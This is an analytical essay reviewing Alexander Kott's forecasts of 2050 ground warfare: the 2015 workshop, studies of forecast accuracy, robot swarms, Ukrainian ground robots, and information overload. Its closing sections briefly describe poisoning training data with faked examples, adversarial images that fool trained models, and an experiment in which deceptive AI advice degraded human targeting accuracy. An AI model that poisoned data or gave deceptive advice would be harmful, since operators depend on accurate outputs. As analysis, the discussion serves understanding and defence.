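# Alexander Kott's forecasts of ground warfare in 2050

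## How the forecasts were made, and how accurate such forecasts have been

Alexander Kott, a specialist in artificial intelligence and cyber defence, managed programmes at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA from 2003 to 2008. He ran the Network Science Division of the US Army Research Laboratory from 2009 to 2016 and later became the laboratory's chief scientist. Between 2015 and 2019 he wrote, alone or with co-authors, a series of reports and papers on what land combat might look like by 2050. They describe a battlefield where machines outnumber people, there is far more information than anyone can take in, and software makes many of the decisions.

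The series began with a workshop in March 2015. *Visualizing the Tactical Ground Battlefield in the Year 2050* (Kott, Alberts and colleagues, 2015) reported the discussions that June. *War of 2050* (Kott, Alberts and Wang, 2015) condensed them for the magazine *IEEE Computer*, which printed the article in December as "Will Cybersecurity Dictate the Outcome of Future Wars?" Two more articles followed in the same magazine. *The Internet of Battle Things* (Kott, Swami and West, 2016) named the network of machines and people forecast for the battlefield, and *How do you Command an Army of Intelligent Things?* (Kott and Alberts, 2017) discussed how to run such a force.

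Three more texts came out in 2018. In February, the US Army Research Laboratory published *Potential science and technology game changers for the ground warfare of 2050*, a 36-page technical report (ARL-TR-8283) by Kott and ten co-authors, with a selection of projections from the year before. In March, Kott's *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things* described what the machines would have to be able to do. In August, the laboratory published *Ground warfare in 2050: How it might look*, an 18-page note (ARL-TN-0901).

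In these texts, an intelligent thing is any networked machine or program that senses, reasons and acts with some independence, and the Internet of Battle Things is the network that connects these things to one another and to soldiers. Autonomy is the degree to which a machine chooses its actions without a person's instruction. A machine with a human in the loop cannot act until a person has decided, while one with a human on the loop acts by itself as a person watches and can step in. A swarm is a large group of machines that coordinate with one another, so nobody has to steer each one. A cyber-defence agent is a program that runs on a military computer and fights hostile software there largely by itself. Cognitive bandwidth is the amount of information a person or machine can take in and use in a given time, and Kott thinks it may become a tighter limit than the capacity of the radio links.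 Command and control is the military's term for management. Kott and Alberts divide it into command, which sets goals, priorities, rules and roles, and control, which adjusts the force's actions as the situation changes.

### The workshop of March 2015

The University of Maryland organised the workshop for ARL and the Army Research Office, and held it on 10 and 11 March at a hotel near the campus. Attendance was by invitation, and the organisers sought people with a record of thinking about what new technology, particularly information technology, means for military operations. The participant table has 29 names, though Kott and colleagues put the number at over 30 in their article. Ten of the 29 came from civilian universities. Others came from the National Security Agency, DARPA, military colleges, think tanks and small technology firms, and one from the news site Defense One.

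The organisers first asked participants to imagine falling asleep in 2015 and waking in 2050 in the middle of a battle, and to consider what they saw and how it differed from 2015. To illustrate a 35-year jump, Kott and colleagues described two earlier sleepers, one who dozed off in 1881 and woke in the First World War in 1916, and one who slept from 1907 to 1942. The man who woke in 1916 would have met machine guns, long-range artillery, reconnaissance aircraft and field telephones, but would still have recognised at least half of what he saw. Some methods were also new. Gunners now used equipment that had once served only for direct fire to hit targets out of their sight. The organisers also told participants not to worry too much about which invention would make a capability possible, since somebody in 1880 could easily have pictured a flying machine in action but hardly have guessed what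 would get it off the ground.

The imaginary battle filled an area of about 100 km by 100 km, which contained a city and large numbers of civilians. Both sides were technologically sophisticated and could fight irregular as well as conventional war. The organisers asked participants not to assume that one side was the United States, because American rules of engagement might implicitly limit what they were willing to imagine. They also excluded current programmes, requirements, policy, budgets, social and geopolitical questions, weapons of mass destruction, purely naval or air matters, and anything unfit for public release. These exclusions kept the discussion unclassified and on the subject, but they also removed most of the factors that decide whether an army ever buys a technology.

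After eight short talks, the participants split into two groups. One discussed "seeing, communicating, understanding, and deciding", and the other discussed moving, shooting and supply. Everybody except the session leaders switched groups halfway through the afternoon. On the second day, each group picked five to ten key elements of its vision and asked what made each one somewhat likely by 2050 and how an opponent could counter it. For example, the group cited the growing acceptance of medical implants as a reason to expect soldiers with enhanced bodies and minds, and suggested that an opponent could beat them with large numbers of ordinary soldiers or machines. The report is based on notes from these sessions.

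The second question is the best part of the design, since enthusiasts for a technology tend to forget that the enemy will respond to it. The first is weaker. It assumed that the development was "somewhat likely", and participants did not have to give probabilities, so nobody in 2050 will be able to tell how confident they were. The invitation list and the framing also influenced the results. The organisers described the event to participants as "Future Cyber Warfighting" and "Information Technologies and Ground Warfighting", so Kott and colleagues' conclusion that information itself will be the decisive domain of war was partly there from the start. They tried to guard against this by asking participants to question the assumption and to consider the physical side of the battlefield too. There is little outside evidence. For the view that intelligent machines will be everywhere, the article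 cites a 2014 study by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who was one of the 29 participants.

Kott and colleagues warn that not every author or participant agrees with every opinion in the report, "or any" of them. Its predictions are therefore the workshop's, and evidence of Kott's own views has to come from texts he published as an author in the usual way.

### A test on the forecasts of the 1990s

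Three years after the workshop, Kott and ARL's director, Philip Perconti, examined how accurate such forecasts have been. Their paper, *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti 2018), looks at attempts, mostly from the 1990s, to describe the weapons of 2020. They excluded works that gave no clear date or few technical details and kept five sources: a 1991 adventure novel by the Army intelligence officer Ralph Peters, a 1996 magazine article by Richard Newman, a 1996 think-tank report by Michael Vickers, the findings of an Army study project as described by Robert Scales, and a 2000 book by Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution. From these they drew 81 statements, such as "A mortar round will be precision guided". O'Hanlon's book was a source for 33 of them.

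Ten assessors then judged the statements. All were senior civilian scientists of the US Army with doctorates and 20 to 30 years of experience, and each rated only statements in fields he or she knew. Every statement got at least four ratings, and there were 637 in all. A forecast counted as entirely true if, by 2020 and in any technologically developed country, one of three things held:

- a system had reached Technology Readiness Level 8, the Pentagon's grade for an actual system that has passed its tests and demonstrations;
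- somebody was offering it for sale;
- somebody was using it in operations, even experimentally.

Assessors could also give partial credit, for example 0.5 for a forecast that was half true, though most ratings were 0 or 1. When assessors disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view rather than the average, and gave extra weight to the assessors who knew the field best and to clear published evidence.

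The average score was 0.76. Counted differently, 66 of the 81 statements (81%) scored at least 0.5, and 72 (89%) pointed to a line of research that had made real progress and was still active. The scores varied a great deal by type of technology:

| Type of technology | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
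| Weapons against targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons against targets in direct view | 0.50 |

The 38 statements in the top three rows, all about information, average 0.87, and the 43 in the four physical types average 0.65. If a forecast needs a score of at least 0.5 to pass, 36 of the information forecasts and 30 of the physical ones passed. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in 200 tries (P = 0.0044). If the score must be above 0.5, the counts fall to 32 and 27, and the evidence for a difference is weaker but still statistically significant (P = 0.035).

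An older study, Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), found the same split among a hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had predicted in 1967 for the rest of the century. A panel judged fewer than half of the predictions good and timely, but about 80% of those in computers and communications. Albright thinks forecasters did better there because computing power was already getting steadily cheaper in 1967, which gave them a trend to follow, but Kott and Perconti call the reasons "far from obvious". The finding matters for the 2050 forecasts because they are mostly about information. If Albright is right, it supports them only as long as the trends of 2015 hold.

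### Why another study found 14%

Other researchers have found much lower accuracy. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that only a forecast's method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. According to Kott and Perconti, 38 to 39% of the study's forecasts with horizons of up to ten years succeeded, compared with 14% of those with horizons of 11 years or more.

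The gap between Fye and colleagues' 14% and Kott and Perconti's 0.76 probably comes mostly from the scoring. Fye and colleagues took forecasts that named a year and counted a success only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of that year. For a forecast made in 1996 for 2020, that would mean within about seven years of 2020, or roughly 2013 to 2027. If the forecast weapon arrived in 2005, the forecast would fail under this rule, but Kott and Perconti would score it as true because the weapon existed by 2020. If the weapon arrived in 2024, the forecast would succeed under Fye and colleagues' rule but fail under Kott and Perconti's. Early arrivals are common, though, as Fye and colleagues found that forecasters overestimated the wait for an event as often as they underestimated it. The 14% also has little bearing on horizons as long as Kott's, because Fye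 and colleagues excluded forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers.

The 14% measures whether forecasts got the date right, while the 0.76 measures whether the things forecast existed anywhere by the deadline. The second test is easier, especially for things that were close to existing when the forecaster wrote. For example, one of the 81 statements, from a book published in 2000, is "Computers will be widely used on the battlefield".

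### What the accuracy study supports

Kott and Perconti had a sensible reason for scoring whether a technology was ready instead of whether it was in use. Armies often field a new weapon only when a war makes it necessary, and the two did not want to mark down a technology forecast because no war had come. But the sleeper who wakes in 2050 sees only what armies have bought and brought to the battle. A prototype that passed its trials in another country would count as a hit in the study, but the sleeper would not see it.

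A smaller worry is that all ten assessors worked for the Army. Both authors worked for its research laboratory, which would welcome their conclusion that long-term forecasts can guide research spending. I see no sign of bad faith, and others can repeat the exercise using the published list. The assessors also gave their verdicts in or before 2018, when the deadline was still about two years away.

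Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' caveats before scoring. If a forecaster had written that a technology might be available if some line of research went well, they changed this to a statement that it would be available. Cautious predictions were therefore scored as if they had been certain. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that O'Hanlon discussed his uncertainties at length and that they had to ignore this, which is one reason they refused to rank the five sources. The score of 0.76 is therefore evidence that forecasters in the 1990s listed mostly the right technologies, but it does not measure whether they knew which of their predictions were shaky.

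The 81 statements are also less independent than the significance test assumes. At least five of those under command and control, all from Newman's article, describe parts of one idea, a live digital map of the battlefield that commanders can see and click on. Some statements contradict each other. Among the nine on weapons against targets in direct view, one is that neither aircraft nor ground vehicles will carry laser weapons, and another is that a combat aircraft will carry a powerful laser. Two others conflict in a similar way over electromagnetic guns. A list with such contradictions cannot score 1.0, but dropping those four statements would raise the physical average from 0.65 to about 0.72 at most, so the gap with information technology would remain.

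A more serious limit is that the study covers only technologies somebody predicted. Kott and Perconti did not count those that arrived without a forecast, though they write that such a miss is "just as serious" as a false prediction. O'Hanlon's review of his own forecasts shows how much this can hide. *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (O'Hanlon, 2018) grades his earlier book, which had sorted 29 technologies by whether they would see moderate, high or revolutionary change. He judged himself broadly right, and 19 of the 29 grades stood, but he revised all eight of his "high" grades, moving seven down to moderate and robotics up to revolutionary. Most of his success came from predicting that things like ships, armour and explosives would change little. He had not adequately foreseen how vulnerable computers would make the forces that relied on them,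 which he thinks may be the most consequential development of the period, yet cyber and electronic warfare scores 0.94 in Kott and Perconti's table.

Kott and Perconti left out predictions about how wars would be fought because these were outside the study's scope. O'Hanlon (2018) argues in *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040* that scientists can often see 20 years ahead from what is already in the laboratory, but that it is much harder to predict how armed forces will combine technologies, or fail to protect themselves against them. An opinion piece in The American Conservative, *Grading the Pentagon's Joint Vision 2020*, calls one such forecast, the Pentagon's blueprint from 2000, naive and shortsighted, though a single hostile opinion is weak evidence. Much of what Kott and his co-authors write about 2050 concerns organisation, such as how machines will form teams and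 who will command them, and the 0.76 does not measure the accuracy of forecasts of that sort.

### Extrapolating 800 years of small arms

Kott's other method was to fit a curve to the past and extend it to 2050. In *Discovering a Regularity*, Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019) tried this on the foot soldier's main weapon, from the medieval longbow to the assault rifle. Small arms have no obvious quantity to plot that is comparable to the number of transistors on a computer chip, which has grown exponentially for decades (Moore's law). The energy of the projectile, for instance, has followed no simple pattern over the centuries.

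So they built one. A "figure of regularity" (FoR) is a combination of a weapon's attributes that grows along a smooth curve over time, whether or not it measures how good the weapon is. They took more than 120 weapons, mostly Western European and American, and four attributes of each: muzzle velocity V in metres per second, maximum effective range D in metres, projectile mass M in kilograms, and rate of fire R in rounds per minute. Then they fitted the exponents and the curve together, which gave

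FoR = 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ × V^2.0 × D^2.35 × M^0.61 × R^0.39

Range counts for most. Doubling it multiplies the FoR by about five, while doubling the rate of fire adds only about 30%. Because the values span several powers of ten, it is easier to work with the logarithm. A longbow of 1180 comes out at about 1.5 and the M27 assault rifle of 2008 at about 6.0. The curve through the data is

log FoR = 1.0 + 8.27 × 10⁻⁶ × (year − 1200)²

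For 2050, the bracket is 850, its square is 722,500, and the logarithm of the FoR is 6.97. The best weapon in the data has a logarithm of 6.18, so the forecast is a rise of about 0.80, or roughly a sixfold increase in the FoR itself.

Kott and colleagues then checked whether known research could deliver such a rise. A 10% higher muzzle velocity would add 0.08, a 70% longer effective range from computerised aiming 0.54, and an 80% heavier bullet 0.16. The total of 0.78 is close to 0.80, but it depends on the choice of 70%. They estimated that range would improve by 50 to 100%, which gives a total of about 0.65 to 0.95. They do not predict that any of this research will succeed, and they warn that a higher FoR does not by itself make a weapon better.

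They chose the exponents to make the curve smooth, so its smoothness is less impressive than it looks. A better sign is that when they fitted the formula only to weapons from before 1800, and again only to those from before 1900, it predicted later weapons with an average error of about 11%. Their choice of curve was partly a judgement call. Of the five they tried, one with a sudden change of pace in 1832 fitted slightly better on two of their three measures, but they preferred the simpler one.

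The equation also overestimates the value for 2018, giving about 6.53 when the best existing weapon scores 6.18. Nearly half of the rise predicted by 2050 would therefore only bring rifles up to the equation's value for 2018. If the best rifle of 2050 falls short of the equation by the same margin, it will score about 6.6.

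## Robots, munitions and soldiers on the 2050 battlefield

Participants in the 2015 workshop expected few soldiers on the battlefield of 2050. Kott and colleagues wrote in the workshop report that a visitor from 2015 would first notice how crowded the battlefield was, with robots greatly outnumbering people. Participants used "robot" for almost anything autonomous, including programs that exist only in networks.

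Many of the robots would be better versions of equipment armies had in 2015, such as sensors left on the ground, small drones and fire-and-forget missiles, which guide themselves after launch. They would range in size from insects to vehicles that can carry a team of soldiers, and some would move like animals. Many, perhaps most, would carry sensors that together would watch "every inch of the battlefield" almost continuously. Others would be single-use munitions, such as missiles that hunt in "wolf packs" and mines that crawl or jump. Computer programs would defend networks, protect electronics on or inside soldiers' bodies, and analyse possible courses of action for commanders.

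Participants thought human control would range from constant management to none. But in their magazine article later that year, Kott and colleagues wrote that anything able to apply force would stay under human control, assuming the combatants complied with a ban on autonomous weapons.

### Kott's list for 2035 to 2050

In December 2018, Kott gave his own list of seven types of intelligent machine in *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense*. He thought they would cover a large share of what AI would do in ground combat between 2035 and 2050.

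| Machine | What existed in 2018 | Job in 2035–2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Off-road ground mover | Vehicles that people drove remotely at low speed, or that drove themselves on orderly roads | Carry soldiers, supplies, weapons and other machines through forest, mountains and rubble; load, recharge and right itself |
| Munition | Guided shells, fire-and-forget missiles, armed drones | Find and defeat targets, dodge countermeasures, and join other munitions against hard targets |
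| Information collector | Drones and ground robots that followed set waypoints or a remote operator | Plan its own route and observations from a soldier's general intent; fly, perch and crawl unseen |
| Information integrator and interpreter | Software that merged images and spotted certain targets | Combine very different sources, infer what the enemy is doing and will do next, and explain its reasons |
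| Course-of-action generator and monitor | Computerised maps, drawing boards and templates | Plan a fast battle with many robots, adjust the plan as it runs, and keep war-gaming alternatives |
| Network management agent | Central controllers that engineers configured | Form and repair the network, and adapt before an attack arrives |
| Cyber-defence agent | Firewalls, intrusion alarms, scripted removal of known malware | Find and defeat hostile software while hiding from it |

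Kott expected most of the munitions to attack enemy munitions and information collectors, so much of the fighting would be between machines. He considered the cyber-defence agent exceptionally important, because enemy malware would attack all the other machines and none of them could survive without the agent's protection.

He was also less optimistic than the workshop about computing power and electricity. Participants assumed that neither would limit the machines, and they imagined mobile nuclear power, wireless power and even tapping the enemy's supply. Kott wrote that battlefield AI would have to run on small, light, low-power processors, since the enemy would interfere with the links to bigger computers elsewhere. Soon afterwards, Kott and Stump wrote in *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield* (2019) that limited electrical power would remain a driving factor in what an army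 could deploy. This view seems more realistic, especially for insect-sized sensors, which have little room for a battery.

### Fewer soldiers, with enhancements

Workshop participants expected teams of humans and robots to be the Army's main units, and thought enhancement would let the humans keep up. Kott and colleagues list exoskeletons (wearable powered frames), implants, direct access to sensors and computers, and possibly genetic engineering. Enhanced soldiers might also need less food and water.

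There would be few soldiers on the battlefield, partly because they would be expensive to equip, train and support, so each would be a valuable target. An enemy could hack or jam the computers they depended on, use radiation, chemicals or germs against them, or attack the suppliers that produced their equipment. Their own side could surround them with protective robots and prepare backup plans that did not depend on them.

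In the magazine article, Kott and colleagues argue that one round of enhancement has already happened, since the smartphone extended people's abilities in a way that nobody could have imagined 30 years earlier. That is a good argument for better devices, but a phone needs no surgery, and a soldier can hand it back. It does much less to support the forecast of implants or altered genes. There was some early work on the link between brains and machines. Kott said in an interview, AFCEA's *AI Will Reboot the Army's Battlefield*, that his laboratory had used signals like those of an electroencephalogram, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, to work out which task a person wanted an AI system to do. (AFCEA is an American association for military communications and electronics.)

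### How a swarm attacks, and how to stop it

Participants expected robots to work in swarms or teams as routinely as soldiers do. A swarm could attack, form a shield or spread out as a field of sensors. It could also warn civilians away from dangerous streets and protect them from stray projectiles. One participant cited a well-known video of small drones performing the James Bond theme as evidence that such swarms were feasible, but those drones did not have to overcome an enemy's efforts to stop them.

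The workshop report by Kott and colleagues lists countermeasures and responses to them, which form a sequence. The sequence could start with a swarm attacking a supply depot.

1. The defender hangs nets around the depot. Some of the robots cut the nets with wire cutters or blow themselves up to make a gap.
2. The defender fires area weapons, which can destroy many robots at once. The swarm spreads out and gathers only for the short time in which it needs a combined effect.
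3. The defender jams the radio links. The robots switch to another means of communication, and the defender would have to jam all of them at the same time.
4. The defender studies how the swarm behaves and builds a model to predict its next move. The swarm's designers add a random element to its algorithms.

Random choice can also help a swarm organise itself. Kott and Stump describe a method in which each robot joins a task with a probability that depends on how many robots the task needs. If a task needs 50 robots out of 200, each joins with a probability of one in four. On average 50 will join, and about 95% of the time the number will be between 38 and 62. Nobody has to assign the robots individually, and the method still works after some are lost, provided the rest adjust the probability.

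Randomness prevents a defender who knows the method from telling which robots will come, but not from predicting roughly how many. A model of the swarm would therefore still be useful to the defender. Kott and Stump wrote in 2019 that military research had been developing cooperative behaviour for drones, but that cooperation between ground vehicles was still largely in basic research.

The workshop report ends by suggesting that defence may find it harder to keep up with attack. It bases this on "various observations" rather than a single argument, but several of its forecasts support it. Sensors everywhere would make it hard to hide, participants thought armour was becoming less useful for its cost, and large numbers of cheap robots could overwhelm most kinds of protection. Each robot would also give hackers another way in. Paulo Shakarian of Arizona State University, one of the report's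 authors, made a related argument in his slides that a defender who only builds higher walls cannot win, because the attacker builds higher ladders. He meant this mainly for cyberwarfare, and his next slide suggested that this view might be flawed.

The opposite conclusion, that the side that stays where it is would have the advantage, is also possible. The organisers asked participants whether troops would be able to move at all under so many sensors and weapons, or would have to make short jumps between strong points in "a new era of trench warfare". Both conclusions can be right if the first is about protection and the second about holding ground, because everybody becomes easier to hit, but an attacker, who has to cross open ground, suffers most.

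### Why off-road movement came first

In the AFCEA interview, Kott named autonomous manoeuvre as his laboratory's top priority for AI research. He said that operators driving robots remotely through difficult terrain could manage only a few kilometres an hour, while the Army needed tens of kilometres an hour. A slow vehicle gives the enemy more time to find and hit it, and cannot keep up with a fast attack.

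Kott thought the Army could not wait for the car industry to solve autonomous driving. Companies were designing self-driving cars mainly for well-defined roads, but a military vehicle has to cross trenches, shell craters and fallen trees, and drive through streets full of rubble and barbed wire. It also has to account for where the enemy can see and shoot, and for pits that somebody may have dug in its path. Machine learning usually relied on millions of clean examples, but a battlefield system might have only what Kott called "dinky, dirty, dynamic, deceptive data", a few dozen or a few hundred examples, some of which the enemy had faked.

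Other parts of Kott's forecast also depend on movement. The ground mover on his 2018 list carries soldiers, munitions and other machines, and he thought such vehicles would be necessary because of the future battlefield's lethality and the distances between units. Remote driving also needs a radio link that an enemy can jam.

### What has happened in Ukraine

Ground robots arrived in large numbers much earlier than these forecasts required. Ryan (2018), in *Human-Machine Teaming for Future Ground Forces*, called it nearly certain that ground forces would use tens of thousands of robots by the middle of the century. Ukraine ordered more than 22,000 ground robots between January and July 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots*. UNITED24 Media is backed by the Ukrainian government, and its figure counts orders rather than deliveries, but the robots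 are certainly in heavy use. Farrell (2026), in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, reported more than 30,000 missions in October, or nearly 1,000 a day, compared with 7,511 in January.

Much of this work is carrying supplies and evacuating people. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Complete 112,000 Logistics and Evacuation Missions in 2026* reports a running total for the year from the defence ministry and DELTA, Ukraine's digital battlefield system. A battalion commander estimated that robots handled about 80% of the Third Army Corps' frontline logistics, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026). The workshop had mentioned supply by small robots only in a list of leftover ideas that also included invisibility cloaks. Kott's 2018 list was closer to current use, since it starts with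 a vehicle that carries supplies.

Ukraine also uses robots to fight. In the autumn of 2026 it sent 28 armed ground robots against Russian positions near the town of Lyman. Some carried grenade launchers or anti-tank weapons, and others carried explosives to blow themselves up. Defense Express attributed the account to Russian sources in *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, wrote that Russian drones defeated the attack, but that Ukraine was building so many robots that the next 28 might get through. This is close to Kott's forecast of machines fighting machines. It is only one battle, but the defenders won it, which fits the trench-warfare question better than the suggestion that defence will fall behind. The same commander who gave the 80% estimate described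 a bomber drone dropping a ground vehicle full of explosives behind Russian positions. The workshop's opening questions had included the idea of munitions that combine air and ground movement.

Losses are harder to establish. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, but Vivdych (2026) pointed out in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* that the Ukrainian General Staff's count since 2022 was only 3,213 on 23 November. The larger figure may include robots that were damaged or hit twice. Both figures are Ukrainian claims about Russian losses, and neither covers Ukraine's own. Still, they suggest that armies now expect to lose ground robots in the thousands.

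The biggest gap in the evidence is that mission counts don't separate robots driven by remote control from robots that found their own way. UNITED24 Media contrasts Ukraine's mass orders with the "more complex autonomous systems" that the Pentagon is pursuing, which suggests that most of the Ukrainian machines are fairly simple, but this is thin evidence. The 28 robots near Lyman were a swarm in Kott's sense only if they coordinated with one another, and 28 operators could have produced the same attack. If most of the robots are remotely driven, Kott was right that armies would need ground robots, but the robots became useful before anyone solved autonomy, the problem he put first.

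Robots in the tens of thousands, robotic supply, and fights between machines have already appeared. Ground robots do not yet outnumber soldiers in an army of several hundred thousand, though robots probably would if small aerial drones were counted. There is no good evidence yet of large swarms that organise themselves in battle, or of ground vehicles that cross rough terrain by themselves at tens of kilometres an hour. No army is known to field soldiers with cognitive implants or altered genes. None of these forecasts has failed yet, because 2050 is still 24 years away.

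The workshop considered force fields likely by 2050, defining them as particles, energy or waves that destroy or interfere with anything coming through. It had less evidence for them than for laser and microwave weapons, where participants could point to years of research and a 2007 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. For force fields, they named no prototype and argued mainly that armies would want them, because armour was losing its value and something had to stop the lasers. That argument doesn't show that force fields can be built. Kott's 2018 list omits them but includes active protection systems, which detect an incoming missile and destroy it before it hits. If those count as force fields, the forecast is modest and was already partly true in 2015. The case for invisibility cloaks is weaker still, as the workshop report gives no reasons for expecting them.

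### Colin Wood's objection

Colin Wood, who served with the US Army in Iraq, criticised this way of thinking a year after the workshop. In *The Human Domain and the Future of Army Warfare*, Wood (2016) cites the workshop report and accepts much of the technology it predicts, but argues that "technological solutions are not enough to win in 2050". One reason is that technology spreads. Armed groups were already flying off-the-shelf drones, and Wood thinks that by 2050 they could be printing swarms of robots, and explosives for them. Another is that opponents find cheap countermeasures, as insurgents in Iraq did when they built bombs to pierce better armour. They can also stop using the technology that an advanced army is good at tracking.

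Kott's main argument is about people. He expects the wars of 2050 to take place mostly in large cities, where soldiers will have to negotiate and settle local disputes as well as fight. Understanding the population there may matter more than better sensors, so he wants the Army to invest in languages, cultural knowledge and long-term relationships with allies.

The workshop participants assumed that both sides would have advanced technology, and asked how an opponent would counter each development. Kott rejected the idea that machines would replace people in war. He told AFCEA that warfare would remain "a contest of human wills, human intellects and human endurance", with intelligent machines always under human control. In their 2015 article, Kott, Alberts and Wang likewise expected the war of 2050 to be "a human dominated affair".

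But Kott is talking about the people who fight, while Wood is also talking about the people who live where the fighting happens and the political reasons for the war. An army could win every battle with excellent teams of soldiers and robots and still fail to get what it went to war for. The workshop excluded social and geopolitical questions, so its forecasts do not address this part of the objection. They describe how battles might look, and Wood is right that an army cannot plan to win a war on that basis alone.

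## Overload, deception and the division of command

Sensors that watch every inch of a battlefield would produce far more information than soldiers could read. Kott argued in March 2018 that cognitive bandwidth might therefore become a more severe limit on an army than communications bandwidth. He expected the number of connected things in an Army brigade to grow by several orders of magnitude. In a large city, the brigade's machines would also encounter those of the enemy and the residents, and a single apartment building might contain thousands. He thought a million things per square kilometre was "not an unreasonable expectation".

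A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a unit is fighting over ten square kilometres of such a city, which contain ten million things. Kott gives no rates for reporting or reading, so the rates here are assumptions. If one thing in 10,000 sends a report worth reading each minute, the unit receives 1,000 reports a minute. If a person can read six a minute, the unit needs about 167 people to do nothing but read. If each report is a text of 1,000 characters, the radio links need to carry only about 130 kilobits per second in total, much less than an ordinary video call.

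The answer depends on the assumptions. If only one thing in 100,000 has something to report, 17 readers are enough. If the things send video instead of text, or the enemy jams most of the links, radio capacity could be the tighter limit. The calculation also leaves out the hardest part, identifying which 1,000 reports are worth reading.

Kott and colleagues had already written in the report of a 2015 workshop that participants expected software to do this. Programs would filter, check and combine information and decide who should receive it, because people would be unable to keep up. Armies now use such software. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and helps identify targets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that 20 people using it in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than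 2,000 in the Iraq war.

But software can also give people more to read. In DASH 2, a US Air Force experiment on planning with machines, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. A person reading six a minute would need almost 17 hours to read one company's output, so there would be too few people to check the machines' work. Critics made a similar point about targeting at a Washington hearing, which Oliverio (2026) covered in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

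### How an enemy would exploit overload

An enemy can make the overload worse without fooling anybody. If hostile software took over 1,000 of the ten million devices in the example and each sent one plausible false report a minute, the unit would have 2,000 reports a minute to read and would need 333 readers. If it still had only 167, about half of the true reports would go unread.

Kott and colleagues wrote in the workshop report that soldiers once got their information from a few trusted sources, but by 2050 would have so many that nobody could easily judge every item. Participants expected convincing fakes to be cheap to make and hard to trace. A few well-placed ones could cause confusion, delay decisions and make people distrust true information.

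The enemy could also fool sensors directly. The workshop's opening questions raised the possibility of swarms built to deceive and hundreds of simulated vehicles for each real one. Participants also expected attackers to feed false inputs to soldiers' senses. In 2018, Kott warned that malware on friendly machines could send false information. Authentication does not expose these false reports, because the sender is genuine. Participants wanted armies to authenticate their sources or rely on trusted ones, but they recognised that an enemy would then try to compromise the trusted sources. An army that relies only on trusted sources also loses any useful information that other sources have.

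Deception works better when the deceiver knows the target's habits. Participants expected armies to model individual enemy commanders' motives, biases, ways of deciding and physical state. Sensors on or inside the body could reveal the physical state. The model would show when a commander was likely to believe a false report. Commanders could respond by creating a misleading public profile, or by delegating decisions to more people than the enemy could model. Participants thought this modeling would still be expensive in 2050, and so practical only for a few key people and fairly uniform populations.

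Their main evidence was that advertisers already model consumers. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because an advertisement can succeed if a small share of a million people respond, while a military deception may need a particular commander to make a particular mistake.

### Whether people would learn to cope

Workshop participants expected people to become much better at handling bad information by 2050, though they did not expect information to be perfect. Kott and colleagues give five reasons in the workshop report: soldiers would have grown up with unreliable information, more data would carry labels describing it, software would help compare sources, displays would improve, and organisations would have more people with different views look at the same information. Kott and colleagues also cite enhanced cognition in their magazine article.

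Kott was less hopeful in 2018. He wrote that "both humans and things are susceptible to deception", and that people would struggle when surrounded by machines whose workings they could not see. People could cope better than in 2015 and still be easy to fool. But an enemy can corrupt the labels, the software and the displays, and comparing several sources or people's opinions helps only if they aren't all wrong in the same way.

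*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which deceptive advice from an AI made people less accurate at identifying targets. Seventeen people watched the view from a drone in virtual reality and had about two and a half seconds to decide whether each object was a target. The AI coloured the aiming mark red for a target and blue for anything else. One version advised instantly, and the other was slower but more accurate. When the advice was right, people scored 87.1% with the fast version and 90.3% with the slow one. When it was deceptive, they scored 50.2% with the fast version and 61.1% with the slow one.

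Baker and colleagues then combined the individual answers to simulate groups. Groups of eight reached 100% accuracy with the slow adviser's deceptive advice but only 74% with the fast adviser's, because people tended to make the same errors. This weakens the hope that adding people will help. However, the participants never worked together. The fast adviser was also less accurate, so speed may not fully explain the difference.

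### Why battlefield data defeats machine learning

Machines are also vulnerable to bad information, which Kott calls "dinky, dirty, dynamic, deceptive data". Each adjective describes a way the battlefield differs from the conditions in which machine learning had succeeded by 2018.

*Dinky* means there are few examples. Kott and Stump contrast this with ImageNet, the large set of labelled pictures, covering 1,000 classes of object, that led to modern deep learning. In deep learning, each example changes the model only slightly, so the model learns very little from a few dozen pictures of a new enemy vehicle.

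*Dirty* data is full of noise and errors. An ImageNet picture has one main subject and a label, but a robot's video may show mostly rubble, with the important object half hidden and no label. Some examples are also misleading, as when an unsuitable action happens to succeed.

*Dynamic* means that the enemy keeps changing tactics and equipment. Old examples go out of date, so an army can't solve the shortage just by collecting for longer.

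*Deceptive* data includes examples that the enemy has faked. If a machine has only 50 examples to learn from, five fakes make up a tenth of its training data. An enemy can also attack after training. Kott and Stump describe how researchers first fooled trained models with altered images, then did so in the physical world, and then without inside knowledge of the model. A large public dataset would ease the shortage of training data, but the enemy can study it too. "If I know your data, I can create ways to fake out your system," Brian Sadler of Kott's laboratory said in Breaking Defense's *Big Bad Data* (2018).

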